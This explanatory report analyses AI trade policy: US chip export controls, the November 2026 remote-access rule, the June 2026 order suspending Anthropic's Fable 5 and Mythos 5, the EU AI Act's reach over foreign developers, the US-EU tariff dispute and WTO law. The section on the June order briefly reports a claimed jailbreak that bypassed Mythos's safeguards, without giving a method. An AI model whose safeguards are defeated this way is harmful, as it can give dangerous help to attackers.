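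These thresholds date from 2023. They aren't among the changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The diffusion rule and sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced quotas, and countries under arms embargoes would have remained barred. The rule would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used in SB 53, but it would have exempted open weights.

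The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused confusion about older rules that the text had amended. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, and it was unclear whether BIS had suspended this requirement too. BIS confirmed in guidance in May 2026 that the requirement still applied because it was older than the diffusion rule (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

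By then the administration had relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. According to Pillsbury (2026), President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X in China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 that were already on sale in the United States. The H200 qualifies because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is over the limit.

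A seller of chips such as Nvidia's H200 has to screen its customers and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. It can ship at most half as many to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. According to Covington (2026), applicants must also affirm that the chips aren't for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that nobody involved is on certain restricted lists.

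Collecting the 25% was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration instead put a 25% tariff on imports of these chips, which come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign army, so the administration was evidently weighing revenue and market share alongside security.

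### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 chip could still rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network isn't an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap.

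The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Johnson describes the 90 days as a grace period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but under the Federal Register text, it applies to these data centres. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day period.

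The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there unusually likely to be passed on to other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for chips they will use themselves, as long as BIS receives the required reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

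The other part concerns the customer and applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will review these applications case by case.

A volume is significant if its total TPP exceeds 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s. At the speed used earlier, 10^15 operations per second per chip, that many chips would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs and more than four years to reach California's 10^26. The limit therefore allows modest projects but makes training a frontier model very slow.

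BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but well for answering users' questions or generating training data.

The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. The owner or operator of a data centre that bought its chips years ago needs a licence to start supplying a Chinese company above the limit. US export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

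Computing power is exempt if it is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. The examples below are invented and use the H200 chip.

| Deal | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank buys 100 chips for its own data centre | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company equips its own data centre in Malaysia to serve European customers | No, but BIS must receive reports | The company has its headquarters in the United States |
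| The same company equips the centre to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese AI laboratory | Yes | The TPP is 15.8 million |
| A French company buys chips and rents 500 of them to that laboratory | No | The TPP is 7.9 million |
| A Japanese company buys chips and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No | Recommender systems are exempt |

The rule also requires factories that make and package chips to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is from a country subject to a licence requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have restricted chips made in a third country.

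BIS also warns that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it, require new licences or downgrade its status under US export law. A European or Brazilian data centre operator therefore has to investigate who owns its customers under a US rule that its own country's legislature did not pass.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The push for the rule thus seems to have come from outside the agency that has to enforce it.

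### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than a week before the order of 12 June. The administration had failed to persuade the company to delay the release. *Suspending Fable 5 access* reports that an official told Axios the administration acted after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models were now subject to export controls.

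Anthropic also understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes its objection that this was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works for some forbidden requests but not most. If Anthropic was right, the order was disproportionate, because a company could fix the flaw or block the affected requests without cutting off everyone abroad. The government has never published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

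Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its national security export controls. The order treated all foreign nationals alike, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, whereas an ordinary deemed-export rule would have distinguished between a Chinese and a British engineer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also cut off its American customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks themselves (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

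Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that these were a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick linked the decision to several commitments, including that Anthropic would actively look for and address security risks. The company also promised to give federal testers access to its models before release, according to Fortune (2026). Trump's order of 2 June had left such access voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it to get its products back on the market.

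The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* said the politics behind the reversal remained unclear, including the role of an alleged link to China and the weight given to American competitiveness.

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. BIS's past position suggests that this isn't an export of the model. According to Wiley, the agency held for years that a company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley was discussing the November rule, but its description fits a chatbot well.

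One possible argument for the government was that a model's answer could itself contain controlled technology, such as a design for a missile guidance system, and that sending it abroad could be an export. This would justify blocking certain answers, but hardly a ban on all use. The 2018 Act also lets the government restrict services that Americans provide to foreign weapons programmes and intelligence agencies, but most of Anthropic's foreign customers have nothing to do with either.

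The case was stronger for foreign employees who work on the models than for those who only use the finished product. A company makes a deemed export when it shows foreign employees controlled source code or technical details, but the deemed-export rule doesn't ordinarily cover just using a program.

The diffusion rule's entry for closed weights was still in the regulations in June, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Even if the government could have relied on that entry, it covered transfers of weights, and a user who queries a model does not receive its weights. BIS deleted the entry in November, so the control list no longer has a separate entry for closed weights.

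The November rule also leaves the question open. It covers remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips in the data centre, but a company that serves a model from American data centres exports no chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly bring remote access under the export control statute. This suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't clearly cover it.

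Three days after the order, Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic complied, and the Commerce Department lifted the order before a court had reviewed it. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company generally has to show that the government exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

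Export law, which distinguishes people by nationality, was also a poor fit for the danger the government described. If a jailbroken model could help someone attack a power station, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, yet the order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. A safety statute could have let the government suspend the model for everyone, or only the dangerous function, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks. Without such a statute, the administration used export law because it was the binding power it had.

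### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the speed used earlier, 140,000 chips working together could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days, but in practice the chips would be scattered among many buyers.

Prosecutors have uncovered a small part of this trade. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Five weeks later, companies could apply to sell H200s to China on the new terms.

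Some chips may also have reached Chinese companies through their foreign subsidiaries during the confusion over the diffusion rule. One anonymous industry source told Reuters that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands, according to Arise News. The sellers may have believed the sales were legal. Johnson also mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

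### China's computing power

The controls have still had some effect despite smuggling on this scale. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia sells millions, and separate controls on chipmaking machines are one reason Huawei makes so few.

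DeepSeek's experience supports both sides. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Yet DeepSeek built a competitive model on H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. It is hard to say by how much, because American companies also spend far more on computing.

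### Lost sales

The cost to American companies is easier to see. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, in the quarter when the United States suddenly required a licence to export its H20 chips. That quarter, it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of them. Later losses are harder to attribute to US controls because, after the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips.

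Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva studied earlier controls on sales to particular Chinese companies in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024). The share prices of affected American suppliers fell by about 2.5% on average, a total loss of $130 billion in market value, and the researchers found little sign that they replaced their lost Chinese customers. The study covers many industries besides AI, but it suggests that suppliers' losses extend well beyond the initial lost sales.

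Nvidia argues that the controls also hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already paying to develop its own chip industry and would have continued anyway. Which side is right depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make. While Huawei can't meet demand, H200 sales to Chinese companies mostly add to the country's computing power. Once it can, those sales would increasingly replace sales of Huawei chips, and Nvidia's argument would be much stronger.

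The order on Anthropic's models also left the company's customers in the United States and abroad without its two newest models for almost three weeks, which gave them reason to try a competitor's. The government has not shown that the order prevented an attack. The order did get Anthropic to work on the risks and accept federal testing, but the company might have agreed to that without a shutdown, since it already had a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI.

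## European and Californian rules as conditions on foreign suppliers

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 affect imports because foreign developers have to meet their terms too, whereas export controls restrict what a country's own companies may sell abroad. A safety rule can affect imports without mentioning trade. If the EU requires a certain kind of brake in new cars, a Korean factory has to fit that brake to every car it ships to Europe. Most frontier models come from American companies, so the EU's rules on them are largely rules on imports.

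A foreign supplier can follow a market's rules everywhere it sells, make a separate version for that market, or stay out of it. Carmakers often make separate versions. AI companies can also vary features and filters by market, but no company wants to pay to train the same frontier model twice. Rules about training therefore tend to shape the model that people outside the regulated market use too.

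### The AI Act's reach outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes those who supply a model "free of charge". For AI systems, the Act also applies where only the system's output is used in the EU. If a Dutch employer sends job applications to an Indian company that ranks them with AI, the Indian company is covered even if it has never sold software in Europe.

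Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a model provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it enters the market. The representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. Article 22 sets a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU's privacy law (the GDPR) and its rules on medical devices also require representatives.

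Italy's dispute with DeepSeek shows why a regulator wants a local contact. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority asked the Chinese company how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That case was about the GDPR, and under the AI Act DeepSeek might not need a representative for its models, because providers of open models below the top tier are exempt. Its V3 model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOPs, a third of the top tier's threshold.

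A developer can also avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a European company then builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. It would have to document a model that it didn't train, which gives it a good reason to choose another one.

### Copyright and training abroad

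EU copyright law lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. According to *Recital 106* in the preamble, this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training takes place, so that companies cannot gain an advantage in Europe by training in countries with weaker copyright rules.

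A company in Texas might train a model on articles from a Paris newspaper that has opted out of such use. Copyright is territorial, so American law governs any copying done in Texas, and the company can argue that it was fair use. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that the EU AI Act's attempt to reach training abroad is in tension with this principle. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), he thinks the Act's recital on the subject creates more confusion than clarity. The law firm Freshfields thinks the Act may require companies to respect opt-outs worldwide unless they keep the model out of the EU.

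The two principles can coexist if the Act is read as a condition for selling in the EU. The AI Office could then fine the company for having no adequate policy, but the newspaper still couldn't sue in Paris over copying done in Texas. California's pork law similarly sets conditions that farmers in other states must meet for their pork to be sold in California.

The company has a reasonable counterargument. Recitals aren't binding, and the article itself only requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright". If EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in Texas, the company arguably has nothing to comply with. The courts haven't settled this. Under another recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the Office monitors whether a provider has a policy and a training summary but doesn't check the data work by work. A company with a well-designed policy that misses some opt-outs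 is therefore at little risk of a fine.

### Models and features that reached Europe late

Europeans have often had to wait for new AI products. These are some of the best-known cases, each with the kind of law that the company or a regulator publicly linked to the delay.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy |
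| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None clearly named |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None clearly named |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition |

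Meta went further with the Llama 3.2 models that can read images. Their September 2024 licence gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU, and the April 2025 licence for Llama 4 repeated the exclusion. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms, which requires it to make some iPhone features work with other companies' products.

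The AI Act's chapter on models can't have been the direct legal cause of most of these delays, because it didn't apply until August 2025. Only the AirPods feature came out after that, and Apple attributed its delay to the DMA. Sora was also late in the United Kingdom, which has no AI Act. Companies may have held products back in anticipation of the chapter, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the chapter began to apply. That release is only weak evidence that the chapter doesn't cause delays, since the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

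Companies also have an incentive to blame laws they want changed. Translation or a shortage of computing power can delay a release too. Privacy and competition law explain more of the delays than the AI Act does. An American export order caused the most abrupt loss of frontier models in Europe so far, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of the AI Act's costs covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. In a 2021 study for the Commission, researchers led by the Brussels think tank CEPS listed the tasks the draft law required, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by typical wages. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put the total at about €29,000, or 17%.

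The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used the study to predict that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers who did the study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only if a company was doing none of the required work already. A company that already tests and documents its software would have much smaller additional costs. The study also predates the chapter on general-purpose models, so neither figure is of much use for estimating the cost of complying for frontier models.

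The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, argued in a submission to the US government that several EU laws are trade barriers. It said that the AI Act, the GDPR, a draft regulation on space activities and other EU laws each cost, or are likely to cost, major American technology companies more than $100 million a year. Such different laws are unlikely to have similar costs, so the figure looks more like a rough minimum than a calculation for each law.

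A cost of $100 million isn't absurd for a frontier developer, though. At $400,000 per person, it would pay for 250 specialists, about seven times the staff of the Commission's model evaluation unit. It would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. But leading developers would employ many of those specialists anyway, and only the extra work counts as a cost of the law. A smaller foreign developer in the top tier would find the same duties harder to afford, since the cost of testing a model doesn't fall in proportion to revenue.

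No study seems to have measured how much trade in AI services the AI Act prevents or encourages. The World Trade Organization's 2025 *World Trade Report* simulated several scenarios in which AI raises global trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, with the largest gains in services that companies can deliver online. But the scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up in technology, and they don't show the Act's effect. The Act could also increase trade if European hospitals and banks bought more foreign AI because they trusted tested models more.

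### The dispute with Washington

The US government officially regards the AI Act as a trade barrier. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) sent its annual report on such barriers to Congress on 31 March 2026. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the report lists the AI Act, as the previous year's did, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions. By contrast, the European Parliament's May 2026 resolution, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, calls the Act a benchmark that can align safety standards while keeping trade "open and predictable".

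Most of the dispute has been about other EU laws, especially the DMA, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach customers. Five of the first six gatekeepers were American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The Washington think tank ITIF argued in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that the DMA discriminates against American companies. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU's technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", as TechInformed reported.

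The rules can be neutral about nationality and still affect American companies most, because they use size thresholds and the largest platforms are mostly American. The evidence suggests that legislators did not choose the AI Act's thresholds for that reason. The Act's top tier depends on computation and applies to European developers too, and in 2023 France tried to weaken the proposed rules on models partly to protect its own company Mistral. The United States has a stronger case against the Digital Markets Act, whose chosen markets and size thresholds closely fit a few American companies. But a competition law for dominant platforms would cover those companies even if legislators had not meant to target them.

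The main American threat is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". The research firm TrendForce (2026) points out that the sanctions can target products unrelated to the dispute. A fine on Google could therefore lead to tariffs on European cars or wine, whose makers have no influence over the DMA.

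President Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case in September 2025 after the European Commission fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). That December, the US Trade Representative warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European services and named Mistral and the German software company SAP among the firms that benefit from access to the American market (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

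The dispute escalated in July 2026. Foo (2026) reported on 21 July, in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, that 25 US lawmakers had asked Trump for trade investigations. Two days later the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the DMA. Trump then announced an immediate investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But a presidential post doesn't open a case, because USTR generally has to publish a notice, define the scope and invite comments first. TrendForce found that USTR had not done so by 27 July, and it seems not to have published a formal notice by early December.

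The administration has also used existing tariffs as leverage. In October the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico report that the United States would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA.

In November the US government proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU. USTR (2026) based them on excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules, and comments on the proposal are due on 5 January 2027. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) gives the proposed rate as 15%, but Elvis Nilsson's *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (2026) reports that the tariff on the affected industries would rise from 15% to 20%, which would conflict with the trade deal of August 2025. That deal averted a 30% American tariff and EU countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports, according to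 Covington (2026).

EU trade ministers discussed relations with the United States on 30 November, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined by video (Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026)). The EU still prefers to negotiate, but some of its leaders are open to a fight over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026). Elvis Nilsson notes that the European Parliament could also vote to end the EU's zero tariff on American imports.

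The United States does not appear to have imposed a tariff on the EU specifically because of the AI Act. That could change if the Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic lead to a fine on either company, which would give the US government a reason to treat the AI Act as it treats the Digital Markets Act.

### California and foreign developers

SB 53 doesn't require a frontier developer to be based in California or the United States, so a Chinese company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations also fits the definition. Alibaba, for example, would have the full duties of a large frontier developer if it trained such a model, because its annual revenue is far above the $500 million threshold.

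California would have more trouble enforcing these duties. A court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough, but posting free model weights on a public website might not be. If the state won, it could collect the penalty from the company's American assets. If the company had none, the state would depend on foreign courts, which generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

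SB 53 also doesn't require foreign developers to appoint a representative, as the EU does, or make compliance a condition of market access. A Chinese developer could therefore ignore the law and keep its Californian users. An American competitor based in San Francisco couldn't take that risk, so the law may in practice constrain domestic companies more than foreign ones.

California could hardly solve this with a border check, because federal officers run customs and models arrive as data over the internet. A state law aimed at Chinese models would also risk conflicting with federal foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions.

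Unlike California, the federal government can ban sales of technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 the Commerce Department used this authority to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. It could try to do the same to a Chinese AI service, but open weights that Americans had already downloaded would be hard to remove.

### The EU's own export rules

The EU controls exports too, under its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. A common list specifies the goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the EU. It covers some powerful computers and chips, and in 2025 the EU added advanced computing components and more chipmaking equipment. The list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models.

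An unlisted model can still need a licence because of how it will be used. If a French company knew that a foreign customer wanted its model for a nuclear weapons programme, it would have to tell the authorities, who could require a licence. The same applies to some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The regulation covers electronic transfers, so sending the weights over the internet could count as an export. But the EU has no general counterpart to the American deemed export rule, so a French laboratory doesn't ordinarily need a licence to show controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Paris.

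Europe's most important AI-related export control restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Netherlands imposed it under American pressure on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment needed to produce the most advanced chips. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would push allies to go further by threatening them with export restrictions. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that this went "much too far". According to Elvis Nilsson, the other EU trade ministers supported him in principle on 30 November but thought it too early to discuss how the EU would respond if the bill passed.

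## Testing AI trade restrictions against world trade law

The United States, the EU and China all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose treaties limit how its 160-plus members may restrict trade. California is not a member, so the US government would have to answer for a Californian law that broke the rules. Only governments can bring complaints. They must first hold talks, known as consultations, with the other side, and can then ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, to rule on the dispute.

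A panel would put an AI trade restriction through a sequence of questions:

1. Does it affect goods or services? The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services.
2. Does it restrict trade in a way the treaty forbids, or treat one member worse than another?
3. If so, does a general exception excuse it, such as the one for protecting human life?
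4. If not, does the exception for essential security excuse it?

The American chip controls probably break the basic rules of world trade law, so their legality depends on the security exception. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was more drastic, but the rules mostly don't cover it. The EU's AI Act would probably survive a challenge.

### Goods or services

An Nvidia chip is a good, while an answer from a chatbot on a server abroad is almost certainly a service. When Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling, WTO judges ruled in 2005 that taking bets over the internet was a service supplied across a border. Model weights are harder to classify. A hard drive that contains them is a good, but WTO members have not agreed on how to treat downloaded files, which they have discussed since 1998.

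The classification matters because GATT forbids most restrictions on exports, while GATS has no comparable rule. GATS mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell services in a member's market. A government that stops its own companies from serving foreigners hurts customers abroad but doesn't keep foreign suppliers out of its own market.

### Export licences and discrimination

GATT Article XI forbids members to restrict exports except by duties, taxes or other charges. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken this rule by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors. In a 1999 case about Indian imports, another panel held that a licence is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse it. The United States, together with the EU and Japan, also used Article XI to win a case in 2014 against China's export quotas on rare earths, and China abolished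 the quotas.

In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) writes that the United States could argue that Article XI's ban on "export licences" covers only licences that share out a quota. As support, he points out that the complainants in the rare earths case didn't use Article XI against Chinese licence conditions unrelated to the quotas. But lawyers leave out claims for many reasons, and in that case they had an easier claim under the terms on which China joined the WTO. Article XI also lists quotas and licences separately, which makes the narrow reading hard to defend.

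Article I contains the most-favoured-nation rule. If a member gives an advantage to goods bound for one country, it must give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. Requiring a licence for exports to China but not to Germany looks like a clear breach. Governments have used security export controls throughout the treaty's history, but Jaffe found no ruling that applied Article I to them.

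In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained to the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that the United States licensed exports to western Europe more readily than exports to the east. The chairman told members to decide the case on the security exception, without first asking whether the licences broke Article I. They sided with the United States by 17 votes to Czechoslovakia's 1.

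### The general exceptions

Article XX excuses measures that serve certain public aims, including measures necessary to protect human life or health or to enforce laws that comply with GATT. A government relying on it must show that its measure contributes to the aim and that no alternative that restricts trade less would reasonably do as well. It also must not discriminate arbitrarily or use the measure as disguised protection.

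A government could use Article XX to defend a ban on exporting equipment that helps people make biological weapons. It would have to produce evidence of the danger and explain why it trusted some buyers more than others. The security exception requires much less evidence, so governments that can plausibly invoke it have little reason to rely on Article XX.

### The security exception

Article XXI(a) lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security, and Article XXI(c) covers duties under the United Nations Charter. Most disputes concern Article XXI(b). A state that relies on it must satisfy its opening words and at least one of its three subparagraphs.

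| Part of Article XXI(b) | What it requires | Who decides, according to the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | The state considers its action necessary to protect its essential security interests | Mostly the state, if it acts in good faith and the link is plausible |
| Limb (i) | The action relates to nuclear materials | The panel, though no case has tested it |
| Limb (ii) | The action relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" | The panel, though no case has tested it |
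| Limb (iii) | The state acts in time of war or "other emergency in international relations" | The panel |

A panel first interpreted the exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed and held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency. It found that the conflict between the two countries was an emergency, regardless of who had caused it. It left Russia to judge what measures were necessary, as long as they had a plausible connection with the emergency. Russia's measures met that test, and it won the case.

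Saudi Arabia partly failed the plausibility test in 2020. It had cut relations with Qatar and refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari sports network. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused the rules that kept Qataris from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no connection between protecting Saudis from terrorism and leaving commercial piracy unpunished.

The United States lost in December 2022 for a different reason. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that its armed forces and critical infrastructure depended on healthy domestic producers. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. The panels found no emergency in international relations, though they didn't reject the link between these metals and defence. Later that month another panel considered an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the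 label "China". It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about human rights there, but said an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

### The American position

The US government holds that panels shouldn't review a security defence at all. Its main textual argument is that the words "which it considers necessary" apply to everything that follows, including the three limbs. The panels answered that the limbs would then place no limit on the defence.

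In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the security exception. Under it, each state would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the circumstances listed in the exception applies. A panel would only note in its report that the state had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes the US argument that litigation over essential security is "futile" because no government would withdraw a measure it thought its security required.

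This fairly describes how governments behave, but it is a poor reason to abolish the review. Under the American reading, any government could escape any GATT rule by citing security. The steel tariffs illustrate the risk, since they applied to Norway and Turkey, two NATO allies. An official interpretation would also need the support of three-quarters of the members, about 125 votes, and many members have exporters to protect.

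The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but it included a remedy for affected countries. They could bring a "non-violation" complaint, arguing that a measure took away benefits they had reasonably expected from the treaty, even if it broke no rule. The state that imposed the measure could keep it but would have to offer something in return. According to the blog, it is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this remedy, since its own proposal doesn't mention it.

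Even if a non-violation complaint is available, it would be of little use against chip controls. Such complaints usually concern tariff cuts that a later policy has made worthless. The United States never promised China a supply of advanced chips, and China knew about American export controls when it joined the WTO in 2001.

### China's complaint about chip controls

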